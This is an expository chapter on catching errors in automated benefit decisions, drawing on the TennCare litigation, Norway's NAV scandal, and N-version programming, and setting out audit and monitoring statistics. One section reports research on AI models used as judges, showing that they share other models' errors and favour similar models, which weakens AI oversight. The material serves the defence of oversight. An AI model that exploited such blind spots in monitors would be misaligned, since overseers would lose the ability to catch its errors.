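In 2019 TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid health programme for people on low incomes, began using new software to decide who still qualified. Medicaid has dozens of eligibility categories, and a person who fails the test for one may pass the test for another. The US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee found in *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024) that for months the software did not reliably load the markers for several categories that protect disabled people who have lost a federal cash benefit.

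Michael Hill and Kerry Vaughn both belonged in a category with generous income rules. On 19 January 2019, when TennCare transferred their records, the software put both in a stricter category. It then found Hill's income too high, and Vaughn received a notice ending her coverage on similar grounds. Anyone who compared the two files would have seen that the software made the same mistake in both on the same day.

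TennCare handled such cases one at a time. Hill's sister appealed in May 2019, and ten days later a legal charity wrote to explain which category he belonged in. TennCare conceded the point in April 2020. Even people who got a decision reversed could lose coverage again. In May 2023 TennCare notified Curtis Amos, who is paralysed and needs eleven hours of nursing a day, that he did not fit any covered group. It reinstated him eight days later and made the same mistake again in June. In August a worker ended his coverage without notice.

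Some errors can keep people from learning that they need to appeal. During the transfer, the software put some people in the wrong household and so gave them the wrong address. TennCare could not tell who they were and relied on them to appeal or reapply, but it was sending their letters to other people's homes. DiJuana Davis learned that she and her five children had lost their coverage only when she called, and she had to miss an operation that TennCare had already approved.

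Case-by-case review can prompt an agency to change a process, and individual cases led TennCare to make one such change. After Carlissa Caudill and others lost coverage because of wrong information about the federal cash benefit, TennCare began in 2020 to ask the federal agency to confirm that a person's payments had stopped before relying on that information. But Caudill had already gone two months without coverage and had avoided treatment for a serious lung disease.

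The class action replaced questions about individuals with questions about the system. The court certified fifteen of them, such as whether the state considered every category before it ended anyone's coverage. To answer them, the court heard from the official who had final say over the software's design and examined the rules the software used to write its letters. Every letter stated that TennCare had looked at the person for different kinds of coverage, which the court found misleading. More than 179,000 people received letters that justified the decision by citing a 95-page set of regulations.

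TennCare (2024) objected in a post-trial brief that the claimants had not connected their claims to evidence of harm to any individual. The court ruled for the claimants, at least in part, on ten of the fifteen questions. The judge found that the agency "sat on its hands for months" before it corrected system-wide errors, according to the public radio station WKMS (2024). However, TennCare's objection reflects a real limit of such cases. Proof that a program skips some categories does not show which people lost coverage as a result, and someone still has to find them.

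### How long it took

| | Robodebt | Idaho | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method takes wide effect | September 2016 | July 2011 | May 2019 |
| The decisive lawsuit begins | 2019 | 2012 | 2020 |
| The method loses in court | November 2019 | March 2016 | August 2024 |
| Time from first row to last | 3 years 2 months | 4 years 8 months | 5 years 3 months |

Some people got help sooner than the table suggests. In March 2014 Winmill ordered Idaho to restore about $16 million in assistance to everyone in the programme, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Judge Halts Idaho Medicaid Cuts After ACLU Lawsuit* (2014). In Tennessee, pandemic rules suspended most terminations between March 2020 and April 2023.

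The lawsuits also depended on people who could keep going for years. The Tennessee judge wrote that nobody should need "luck, perseverance, or zealous lawyering" to receive benefits they are entitled to. In Idaho, the claimants' lawyers had done $400,000 worth of work by 2016 without payment from the state. Litigation can also delay the testing that would reveal a flaw. An Idaho manager testified that the state had always meant to test its formula regularly but had stopped on legal advice while the case was in court.

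## When the reviewer shares the system's mistake

The tribunal members who rejected Robodebt's averaging went back to the law and asked what a person had earned in each fortnight. If they had started from the department's method, they might have upheld the debts. A second check removes an error only if the reviewer doesn't repeat it, and reviewers who rely on the same data, guidance or training as the system will often make mistakes in the same cases.

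### The arithmetic of a second check

Let q<sub>1</sub> be the share of cases that the system gets wrong, and q<sub>2</sub> the share that the reviewer would get wrong. Let r be the correlation between their errors on the same case, unlike the earlier r, which compared errors in different cases. For a yes-or-no decision, an error survives if both are wrong, and the probability of that is:

q<sub>1</sub>q<sub>2</sub> + r√[q<sub>1</sub>(1 − q<sub>1</sub>)q<sub>2</sub>(1 − q<sub>2</sub>)]

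The first term is the chance that two independent errors coincide. The second is the covariance of the errors, which equals their correlation multiplied by their two standard deviations. If both the system and the reviewer are wrong 5% of the time, the results are:

| Correlation (r) | Cases in which both are wrong | Share of the system's errors that the reviewer misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
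| 0.1 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

Even a modest correlation can hide a complete failure in one group. Suppose staff in the running example review all 100,000 claims. They check everything against the original documents except monthly income, which they copy from the program. They therefore misjudge all 1,000 claims affected by the coding flaw. Suppose they also misjudge 5% of the others.

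The check removes 2,850 of the 3,000 scattered errors but none of the errors caused by the flaw, so the flaw's share of all errors rises from 25% before the check to 87% after it. Yet r is only about 0.2, because most of the system's and the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated slips. A manager who looked only at the total would see that the reviewers had caught 71% of all errors.

### A law misread at every level

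The clearest example of a shared mistake comes from Norway, where people made it without software. Three Norwegian sickness benefits required recipients to stay in the country unless they had permission to travel. Norway is outside the European Union but follows many EU rules as a member of the European Economic Area (EEA). Those rules override Norwegian law and let recipients travel within the EEA without losing their benefit.

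NAV, the Norwegian welfare agency, enforced the requirement anyway. Eriksen and Ikdahl (2025) explain in *On the Edge* that NAV treated people as rule-breakers if they went shopping in Sweden or visited family in Germany without permission. It stopped their benefits or demanded repayment, and some went to prison for fraud.

Norges offentlige utredninger's *Blindsonen* ("The blind spot", 2020) is the report of a government-appointed committee that investigated how this happened. NAV misinterpreted the European rules in its internal circulars, which told staff how to apply the law. The National Insurance Court, a tribunal that hears benefit appeals, did not specifically consider the question until 2017. NAV often reported people to the police if they had received more than about 60,000 kroner while abroad without permission. Prosecutors and criminal courts then adopted NAV's reading of the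 law.

Four independent checks that each missed 5% of errors would together miss about one in 160,000. The Norwegian checks were far from independent because each institution relied on the same mistaken reading of the law. Criminal courts demand stronger proof than a benefits office, but stronger proof that someone went to Spain doesn't show whether the trip was lawful.

In 2017 some members of the tribunal noticed that the circulars were wrong, but several colleagues continued to decide similar cases without considering the European rules. NAV reported another 33 people to the police between August 2017 and the change of practice in 2019. A court convicted someone as late as 17 September 2019, six weeks before the government made the error public.

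In 2021 the Norwegian Supreme Court confirmed that the requirement had violated European law, which meant some of its own earlier decisions were wrong. Eriksen and Ikdahl, who date the error to 1994, report that it affected at least 7,510 people and 64 convictions. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Fritt Ords Honnør til ofre for trygdeskandalen* puts the number of wrongful convictions above 80. In November 2026 a European court rejected complaints from three people who thought the state had treated them unfairly, according to Skipperø's *Klagde til europeisk domstol, fikk nei* (2026).

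The committee called European law a blind spot for almost everyone involved. Eriksen and Ikdahl disagree, because some officials had considered the problem. In 2010 the head of NAV asked the ministry whether a tribunal ruling on unemployment benefit might affect other benefits. A 2014 study, quoted in a document from the Norwegian parliament, concluded that the requirement could not apply within the EEA. According to Teknisk Ukeblad, the decision to release that study came only in April 2026.

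I find Eriksen and Ikdahl's account more convincing, though even on their account the reviewers were no more independent. A judge could not learn from doubts that officials kept inside the administration. According to the book *Hvem skal passe på rettsstaten?*, NAV also dealt with each warning separately.

### Programmers who make the same mistake

People can make the same mistake without seeing each other's work. In the 1970s, engineers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a version of a critical program and the versions vote on each answer. The method could be very reliable if the versions failed independently.

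Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at universities in Virginia and California wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system from the same specification, which they were told not to discuss with one another. After each program had passed 200 preliminary tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another program they had checked extensively.

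Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent.

One program from Virginia failed 323 tests, and one program from California failed all of those tests too. Fewer than one shared failure would be expected by chance. The correlation between the two programs' failures was about 0.59. On those tests, comparing their outputs would have exposed a failure only if their wrong answers differed.

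Some of the shared faults came from the same gaps in mathematical knowledge. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and at least two programmers checked for only one of these. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, and rounding led to wrong answers in borderline cases.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may catch the unusual mistakes and leave common misconceptions. The reviewers in the running example do something similar when they remove the scattered errors and leave the flaw.

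The experiment covered one problem and fairly short programs, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson caution that the result may not extend to other programs, and they do not conclude that N-version programming is useless. Some supporters of the technique criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

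### Reviewers who learn the system's errors

A reviewer may also learn to make the same mistakes as a system by working with it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose a fictional disease from images of dark and light cells. A sample with more dark cells than light ones was positive for half the participants and negative for the other half. Some participants also saw recommendations from a simulated AI, which were always wrong for samples with 40% dark cells and correct for all others.

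In an experiment with 199 people, those who used the AI misclassified 35% of these samples, compared with 6% for people working alone. After the researchers switched the AI off, the people who had used it still misclassified 18%, compared with 5% for the others.

Another experiment found that practice without the AI did not protect people. Participants who began alone misclassified 7% of the samples in question, but 37% once the AI was advising them. About 81% of the participants in the experiment noticed that the AI made mistakes, which means many people followed it even though they knew it was unreliable.

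In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) found that telling people that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes roughly halved their error rate on the affected samples, both while the AI was on and after it was turned off. But in a further experiment, people who were warned and used the AI still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

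The task was artificial, and the participants were students and online volunteers rather than trained reviewers. Still, *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people also learned biases from AI in several other kinds of task, including one with a widely used image generator. Hiding the system's answer from reviewers may therefore not be enough if they have spent years working with the system.

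### When one model checks another

An organisation might try to avoid human habits by having a second AI model check the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined whether different language models make different mistakes. One of its datasets had 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random.

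Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. A model that makes the same mistake as the model it is checking will mark the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models for this reason.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of similarity called CAPA:

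CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models with given accuracies would agree if they answered independently and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, they would both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong option 1.3% of the time, so they would agree on 65.3% of questions. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The full measure also accounts for how confident each model is in each option.

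Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model did better, getting 51% correct against the smaller Qwen model's 41%. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. The study shows a correlation and doesn't establish why it exists.

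Research on newer models finds the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Leading models' errors were much less correlated with those of smaller, openly available models (0.07 on average), but the smaller models were right only about 66% of the time.

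Putting these figures into the formula gives a rough comparison of two ways to check a leading model that is wrong 8% of the time:

| Second judge | Share of the first model's errors it repeats | Correct answers it disputes, per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 60% | 3 |
| A smaller open model | 45% | 30 |

The smaller model would catch more of the first model's errors despite being much less accurate, but someone would have to deal with ten times as many false alarms. Mixing leading and smaller models doesn't always improve a majority vote, either. On one set of comparisons, the three leading models' vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a panel of eleven that included smaller models.

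Adding more judges of the same kind helps little. A panel is worth roughly n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r] independent votes, where n is the number of judges and r is their average correlation. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families and found an average correlation of 0.39. The formula gives 2.2 votes for this panel, and adding similar judges could never raise that above about 2.6. Human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes across three datasets. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions.

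A reviewing model may share the system's errors even if it is a different type of model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built for making decisions and found that their errors were correlated. Possible causes include shared training data and unstated conventions in the human ratings. If the ratings relied on such conventions, the models may not always have been at fault.

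Jo and colleagues' work, discussed earlier, suggests that some of the correlation between models comes from the difficulty of the questions. This helps explain the errors, but it doesn't help catch them. If a case is so hard that both the system and the checker get it wrong, the person affected still gets the wrong decision.

### Making a reviewer more independent

Having the reviewer use different evidence is often the most direct remedy. In the running example, a reviewer can find the wrong income by working from payslips, but not by copying the program's monthly figure. In Norway, the equivalent was to read the European regulation itself instead of NAV's circular. Norges offentlige utredninger called for more expertise in European law at every stage and for prosecutors to take responsibility themselves for assessing the work behind NAV's reports.

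This takes time and specialist staff, and it can make decisions less consistent. After 2017, for instance, the Norwegian tribunal could decide similar cases differently depending on which members heard them.

In a blind re-decision, the reviewer decides the case before seeing the system's answer, so the answer cannot influence the reviewer. But this does not correct a wrong income figure already in the file. Vicente and Matute's experiments also suggest choosing reviewers who have not worked with the system, but such reviewers may be hard to find in an agency that has used it for years.

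If a full decision takes half an hour, repeating all 100,000 decisions in the running example would also take 50,000 hours, or about 30 full-time staff for a year. The reviewers would lose the benefit of the system's advice in the many cases where it is right.

An agency could instead use a second program that works differently. It could, for example, estimate a claimant's yearly earnings from payslips and divide by twelve, without using the first program's conversion from four-weekly to monthly wages. Producing several versions used to multiply the cost of development, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made it much cheaper. Versions written by similar models may still share mistakes. Knight and Leveson thought developers should study the failures that versions share and design against them, instead of hoping that separate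 teams would make different mistakes.

Someone also has to decide what happens when the two programs disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red if its two programs disagreed. A benefits agency has no equally safe default. If it withholds payment until someone investigates, an eligible claimant may be unable to pay the rent, and if it pays at once, the claimant may later have to repay it.

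## Methods for monitoring the whole caseload

A reviewer who works from payslips can correct a wrong income figure, but still sees only one claim at a time. To learn that the program distorts every four-weekly wage, an agency needs to deliberately set up monitoring of the whole caseload. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how managers can lose sight of front-line decisions once software replaces the staff who made them. Auditors could ask those staff to explain their decisions, but software may keep no record of how it reached a decision, and people may be unable to read the rules it has learned from data.

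Monitoring methods differ mainly in what they compare the program's decisions with.

| Method | Compares the program's decisions with | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| Known-answer tests | Answers worked out in advance for invented cases | A reliable statement of the rules |
| Random audits | A full re-examination of real cases | Skilled staff and independent evidence |
| Control charts | The program's own past results | Consistent records over time |
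| Calibration by group | What later happened to people | Outcomes, and data on group membership |
| Before-and-after comparison | Results from an earlier version or period | The date of the change, and old records |
| Prospective benchmarking | Decisions that people make separately | A random share of cases set aside for people |
| Automated group search | Results in other groups | A large set of decisions, ideally already marked right or wrong |

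### Testing the program on cases with known answers

In a known-answer test, the tester invents a case, works out the right result from the rules, and checks whether the program reaches it. Escher and Banovic (2020), in *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology*, did this to "Do I Qualify?", a Pennsylvania website that tells households whether they are likely to qualify for five kinds of benefit. The website gives advice, not decisions, but the method is the same for a program that decides claims. It does not require access to the source code, which the researchers did not have. They worked in four steps:

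1. They built 68,983 realistic test households, mostly from census survey records.
2. A script entered each household into the website and saved the answers.
3. A researcher trained in both law and computer science turned the statutes and policy manuals into a second program, which produced the right answers.
4. They compared the two sets of answers and looked for what the households with conflicting answers had in common.

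The website found none of the households eligible for subsidised child care, although 3,198 of them were eligible even on the strictest reading of the rules. It also found a family of five with an income of $828,500 eligible for free or reduced-price school meals, for which the income limit was $55,815.

Researchers could trace some conflicts directly to a cause. The website found a family of four ineligible for food assistance when the parents earned $39,000 and their 16-year-old son earned $5,000. The income limit was $41,200, but the rules ignore the wages of a schoolchild who lives with a parent. When a researcher entered the same family again with the son's wages at zero, the website found them eligible, so it had evidently been counting his wages.

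In the running example, a tester could enter a wage of $1,200 every four weeks and expect a monthly income of $1,300. If the program displays the monthly figure, any four-weekly wage will expose the flaw. If it displays only the final result, the tester needs a case with a true income just under the limit, and only 1% of cases in the caseload would qualify. Testers therefore need to add cases for every pay interval and on both sides of every threshold, even if such cases are rare.

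The test is reliable only if its expected answers are correct. Pennsylvania's cash assistance manual still described a programme that the state had closed a month before Escher and Banovic collected their data. If they had coded that chapter as written, they would have recorded an error where the website followed the law. The opposite mistake, passing a faulty program, is harder to notice. It happens when the tester misreads a rule in the same way as the programmer. Invented cases also bypass the scanners and data feeds that real claims go through, so they do not reveal faults there. A test against the specification also cannot show that the specification is wrong. The health care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted costs as intended, and the fault was the choice of costs as the target.

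Metamorphic testing checks whether two answers are related as they should be, which can be clear even when nobody is sure of the right answer. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) applies it to American tax software. For example, a blind taxpayer should never owe more than a sighted taxpayer in otherwise identical circumstances. In the running example, someone who earns $15,600 a year should have the same monthly income whether the employer pays every month or every four weeks. If the program gives $1,300 for one and $1,408.33 for the other, the tester can tell that at least one figure is wrong without knowing which.

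Simple comparisons between taxpayers miss some faulty tax programs. In an example from Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues, a single American owes 10% on the first $11,600 of income and 12% on the next band, or $2,168 on $20,000. A program that wrongly applies 12% to all income calculates $2,400. It still passes a test that higher income doesn't reduce the tax, because the tax it calculates rises with income. The researchers therefore add tests that compare how fast the tax rises below and above a threshold. The faulty program fails such a test because its rate is 12% on both sides.

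### Re-examining a random sample

In a random audit, the agency randomly selects real decisions from the whole caseload, and experienced staff decide each case again from the original evidence. The sample includes people who never appealed and people the program wrongly paid.

Suppose a flaw affects a share p of all decisions. The chance that one randomly drawn file escapes it is 1 − p, and the chance that n files all escape it is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. So the chance of drawing at least one flawed case is:

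1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

The coding flaw in the running example affects 1% of decisions, so a random sample of 299 files has a 95% chance of including at least one affected decision. For a flaw that affects one decision in a thousand, the same chance requires 2,995 files. The sample size hardly depends on the size of the caseload, so an agency with ten million claims needs about the same number of files as one with 100,000.

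Drawing a flawed case is much easier than recognising the flaw. A sample of 500 files contains about 20 errors, of which only about 5 come from the flaw, and there is a 12% chance of drawing fewer than three. An auditor who reads the 20 errors one after another is not much better placed than the appeal reviewers were. Sorting the files by the claimants' characteristics helps a great deal:

| Pay interval | Files in the sample | Errors | Error rate |
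|---|---|---|---|
| Four-weekly | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| All others | 490 | 15 | 3% |

If four-weekly earners had the same 4% error rate as everyone else, only about one in 46,000 samples of ten files would contain five or more errors. The auditors can make this comparison only if they record the pay interval in all 500 files, including the 480 without errors.

An agency that already suspected a problem with four-weekly pay could draw 100 files from that group alone and would find about 50 errors from the flaw. An agency with no such suspicion can draw a few dozen files from each of many groups, so that small groups are sure to be included. It then has to weight the groups properly when it estimates the overall error rate. The simple sample of 500 needs no weighting and gives an estimate of 4%, plus or minus 1.7 percentage points. Reviewing that sample takes 250 hours at half an hour a file, compared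 with 50,000 hours for the whole caseload.

An audit will miss errors caused by a wrong standard in the program if it applies the same standard. If the auditors copy the monthly income from the program's records, they will miss all five errors from the flaw, and the agency will report an error rate of 3% that looks reliable because it comes from a random sample.

### Watching a rate over time

Control charts are cheaper because they use figures that the agency already has. An analyst plots a rate every week, such as the share of claims refused, and draws limits around its usual value. If the usual rate is p and the agency decides n claims a week, the limits are:

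p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard deviation of a weekly rate when only chance makes it vary. Suppose the agency in the running example refused 20% of claims before the flaw appeared, both overall and among four-weekly earners. It decides about 1,923 claims a week, so the limits are 17.3% and 22.7%. The rate would fall outside these limits by chance alone about once in seven years.

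The flaw raises the overall refusal rate to 21%, which is well inside the limits. The rate then has about a 3% chance of crossing the upper limit each week, so the average wait for an alarm is 32 weeks. A separate chart for four-weekly earners detects the flaw much sooner. About 38 of them claim each week, so the limits are much wider, at 0.5% and 39.5%, but their refusal rate rises to 70% and an alarm is almost certain in the first week.

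Separate charts also produce more false alarms. An agency with a chart for each of 200 groups could expect a false alarm about every two weeks.

The formula also assumes that weeks differ only by chance, which is rarely true. Students apply at the start of term, seasonal workers apply in winter, and a backlog of difficult claims may be decided in the same week. With a large caseload the limits are narrow, so this ordinary variation sets off many alarms. One remedy is to calculate how many standard deviations each past week was from the average. If those figures have a standard deviation of 1.7 instead of 1, the analyst makes the limits 1.7 times as wide. In the example, the limits become 15.3% and 24.7%, and the chance that the one-point rise sets off an alarm in a given week drops from 3% to 1%.

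A cumulative-sum chart is better at finding small changes that last. It adds up the weekly deviations instead of judging each week separately:

S<sub>t</sub> = max(0, S<sub>t−1</sub> + x<sub>t</sub> − p − K)

Here x<sub>t</sub> is this week's rate, S<sub>t−1</sub> is last week's total, and K is a small allowance that stops chance variation from building up. The alarm sounds when the total exceeds a limit H. K is often set to half a standard deviation and H to five, which in the example are 0.46 and 4.56 percentage points. A week at 21% is one point above the usual rate, so it adds 1 − 0.46 = 0.54 points to the total, which passes H in the ninth week. Actual weekly rates vary around 21%, but the average delay is still about nine weeks, compared with 32 for the ordinary chart, and false alarms are no more frequent.

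Analysts usually set H by choosing an acceptable average time between false alarms (*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, 2025). According to *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect when medical AI gets worse, the method suits subtle and gradual change. One drawback is that the total must be reset to its initial value after each alarm (*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, 2025). An alternative is to plot a moving average that gives the most weight to recent weeks.

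Control charts detect changes in a rate, so they all miss a flaw that the program has contained since its first day. If such a flaw has kept the refusal rate among four-weekly earners at 70% from the start, 70% is the baseline and the chart stays flat for years. An alarm does not prove there is an error, either, since a change in the law or in who applies can move the rate just as far.

### Checking predicted risks against outcomes

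Some programs predict a risk instead of applying a rule. To check whether the predictions are calibrated, an analyst sorts people into bands by score, waits for the outcomes, and compares the average predicted risk in each band with the share of people who had the outcome. The analyst then repeats the comparison within each group of interest, because overestimates for one group can cancel out underestimates for another.

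Suppose a tool estimates a 30% risk of reoffending for each of 800 people, half in the north of a country and half in the south. In all, 240 reoffend, as predicted.

| Region | People | Predicted to reoffend | Reoffended | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 400 | 120 | 90 | 22.5% |
| South | 400 | 120 | 150 | 37.5% |

The standard deviation of the number who reoffend in a group of 400 is √(400 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 9. The counts in both regions are more than three standard deviations from the prediction, which would seldom happen by chance.

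Detecting smaller errors requires much larger groups. The wrong drug parameter in the Dutch tool OxRec lowered a 40% risk to about 38%. That two-point difference equals three standard deviations only in a group of about 5,400 people with the same score.

Analysts also have to wait two years to check a two-year prediction, and the tool keeps scoring people in the meantime. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* adapts the cumulative-sum chart to this problem, so that analysts can add each outcome as it arrives instead of waiting for a full batch.

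Some outcomes are never observed. A lender learns whether the people it approved repaid their loans, but not whether the people it rejected would have. Decisions can also change outcomes. If close supervision stops some high-risk people from reoffending, an accurate tool will appear to have overestimated their risk.

Calibration measures how well a program's scores match the outcome it predicts, which in Obermeyer and colleagues' study was cost, not illness. An analyst should therefore check the scores against at least one outcome that matters to the people affected, even if the program was not built to predict it.

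Comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to each one. Many agencies never record ethnicity, and European data protection law restricts the use of such data even where it exists. Analysts sometimes guess ethnicity from surnames or addresses, but wrong guesses make real differences look smaller. If two groups are the same size and 20% of each is put in the wrong group, a ten-point gap will appear to be six points.

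### Comparing results before and after a change

Flaws often appear with a new version of the software, a new data supplier or a new form. If the agency knows the date of the change, it can compare claims from before and after it.

Suppose the coding flaw came with an update on 1 July. The analyst first compares each input field in June and July, checking its average, how often it is blank and how often each category occurs. The monthly income recorded for four-weekly earners has risen by about 8%, although the wages on their payslips have not changed. This suggests that the system is converting their wages from four-weekly to monthly twice, because a second conversion would add about 8%.

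The refusal rate among four-weekly earners has risen from 20% to 70%, while everyone else's is still 20%. If a change in the economy had also raised refusals by three points in both groups, the rates would be 73% and 23%. Subtracting the second group's rise from the first's would still give (73 − 20) − (23 − 20) = 50 points, because the shared rise cancels out.

Running the old and new versions of the program on the same stored claims rules out a change in who applied as the cause of any difference in results. The two versions would disagree on 1,000 of the year's 100,000 claims, and all 1,000 claimants would be on four-weekly pay. The agency can run this comparison only if it has kept the old program and the original inputs.

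Comparing two versions of a system won't reveal a flaw that both contain. A first version has no predecessor to compare it with, except perhaps the staff who used to decide the claims. And when other things change at the same time, reviewers may attribute a difference in results to the wrong change. Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, describe how the US Social Security Administration compared offices that had chosen to process similar cases in batches with offices that had refused. Any reduction in errors might have come from keener managers, who were perhaps more likely to volunteer.

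Averages can also hide a serious fault in the data. In the earlier example, every figure in an earnings file had slipped down a row. The file still held almost exactly the same wages, so the average, the spread and the number of blanks barely changed. To find the fault, an analyst would have to compare each person's wages with their own wages from the month before.

### Keeping a random share of cases for people to decide

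Engstrom and Ho propose prospective benchmarking to remedy the weaknesses of retrospective evaluation. When an agency adopts a tool, it sets aside a random share of new cases for staff to decide without it. Because the cases are assigned at random, the two sets should be alike in every other respect, including the managers and the state of the economy. The Social Security Administration, for instance, could switch off Insight, its software for flagging possible faults in disability decisions, in a random set of cases and compare the results.

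Comparing overall results for the two sets may not be sensitive enough. If people decide 2,000 claims in the running example and refuse 20%, while the program refuses 21% of the rest, the difference is about what chance would produce. The agency learns much more if the program also processes the 2,000 claims and the staff don't see its answers. About 40 of the claimants will be on four-weekly pay, and staff who work from payslips will award benefits to about 20 whom the program would have refused. Someone still has to examine each disagreement, because the staff make mistakes too.

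The method also works on software an agency has bought from a contractor who will not reveal the code. It keeps some staff in practice at deciding cases, so the agency does not lose the knowledge it needs to notice when the software goes wrong.

Engstrom and Ho acknowledge several weaknesses. Staff who have worked with a tool may learn to look only for the problems it flags and miss the others. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, people kept making a simulated AI's mistakes after it was switched off, which suggests that this danger is real. Engstrom and Ho would include people with long experience from before the tool was introduced, but those people will eventually retire.

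Staff may also have a stake in the result. Those who fear for their jobs may work unusually hard to find things the software cannot detect, and those who like the software may decide as they expect it to. Engstrom and Ho suggest having teams make the decisions, so that it is harder for one person to skew them. They are not very concerned about staff working harder than usual, since this may uncover errors that the agency can then correct. They do not specify how many cases to set aside or how often to repeat the exercise.

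Random assignment also disadvantages some claimants. Those assigned to people get worse or slower decisions if the tool is better than people, and everyone else does if the tool is worse. The agency won't know which group is worse off until it has compared the two.

### Searching for groups with high error rates

Most of these methods easily find the flaw in the running example once someone thinks to look at pay intervals. A computer can instead search thousands of groups of cases for those with unusually many errors. Machine-learning researchers call such a group an "error slice" and the search "slice discovery". *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) starts from the observation that a single error is often part of a wider pattern.

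In tables of records, such as benefit claims, the search usually combines recorded facts, for example "paid every four weeks and under 25". The number of combinations grows very quickly. With 40 yes-or-no facts about each claimant, combinations of up to three facts can define 82,240 groups.

Testing many groups produces false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, a search through 200 groups will flag about ten even if the program treats them all alike. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of groups, which here lowers the threshold for each group to 0.025%. This threshold is so strict that it misses many real differences.

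The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It aims to limit the average share of false alarms among the groups reported, to 10% for instance. The analyst ranks the m groups by p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if only chance were at work. The analyst then finds the last group in the ranking that satisfies:

p-value ≤ rank × 10% ÷ m

That group and every group ranked above it go into the report. With 200 groups, the limit is 0.05% for the first, 0.1% for the second and so on. The four-weekly earners in the audit of 500 files had a p-value of about 0.002%, so they would pass either correction.

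Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025) show in *SubROC* that an uncorrected search can mislead. They searched data on income, bank marketing and credit for groups in which a model ranked people poorly. A basic search using a standard measure of ranking returned the five worst groups in each of five datasets, but only one of those 25 groups passed a significance test on separate data. The groups averaged fewer than 30 people, so a few unlucky errors could look like a pattern. The full method favours larger groups and discards any that fail the test.

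Siegl and colleagues also introduced a deliberate error by reversing the model's predictions for a group of 54 people. Their full method ranked this group first when it used the standard measure, but missed it with two other measures.

A second way to estimate false alarms is to test fake groups that have no real connection to the errors. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) creates each fake group by shuffling the labels for a property such as "long question" among the cases, which keeps the group the same size. Suppose 12 of 200 real groups and 5 of 1,000 fake ones exceed some threshold. Fake groups exceed it 0.5% of the time, so about one of the 200 real groups would do so by chance, and about one of the 12 reported is probably false. Each real group that exceeds the threshold must then show a difference in the same direction, and of at least ten percentage points,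 in cases held back from the search.

The method was tested on a language model's answers to 160 questions about linked tables. The model got 65% of the questions with long chains of lookups wrong, compared with 7.5% of the rest, and the method confirmed this pattern. It found nothing in two public sets of questions, but these were also small, with 150 and 115 questions. In simulations with samples of these sizes, the method confirmed a real gap of 5 to 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. It detected a gap four times out of five only when the gap reached about 36 points, or 46 in the smallest sample. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure did equally well on the real data and raised fewer false alarms when there was nothing to find.

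An agency that searches a small audit and finds nothing has therefore learned very little. Search programs also tend to skip small groups. Siegl and colleagues required at least 20 people in a group, but an audit of 500 files contains only about ten people paid every four weeks, and about five if the agency holds half the files back to check its findings. The agency would need to audit about 2,000 files to have 20 such people in each half.

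The agency could avoid that expense by searching for groups with high refusal rates, since it knows the outcome of all 100,000 claims. The search would find the 2,000 claimants paid every four weeks, 70% of whom were refused. It would also find people with large savings, whom the law may exclude. Because a high refusal rate can be correct, the search can only suggest which files the auditors should open.

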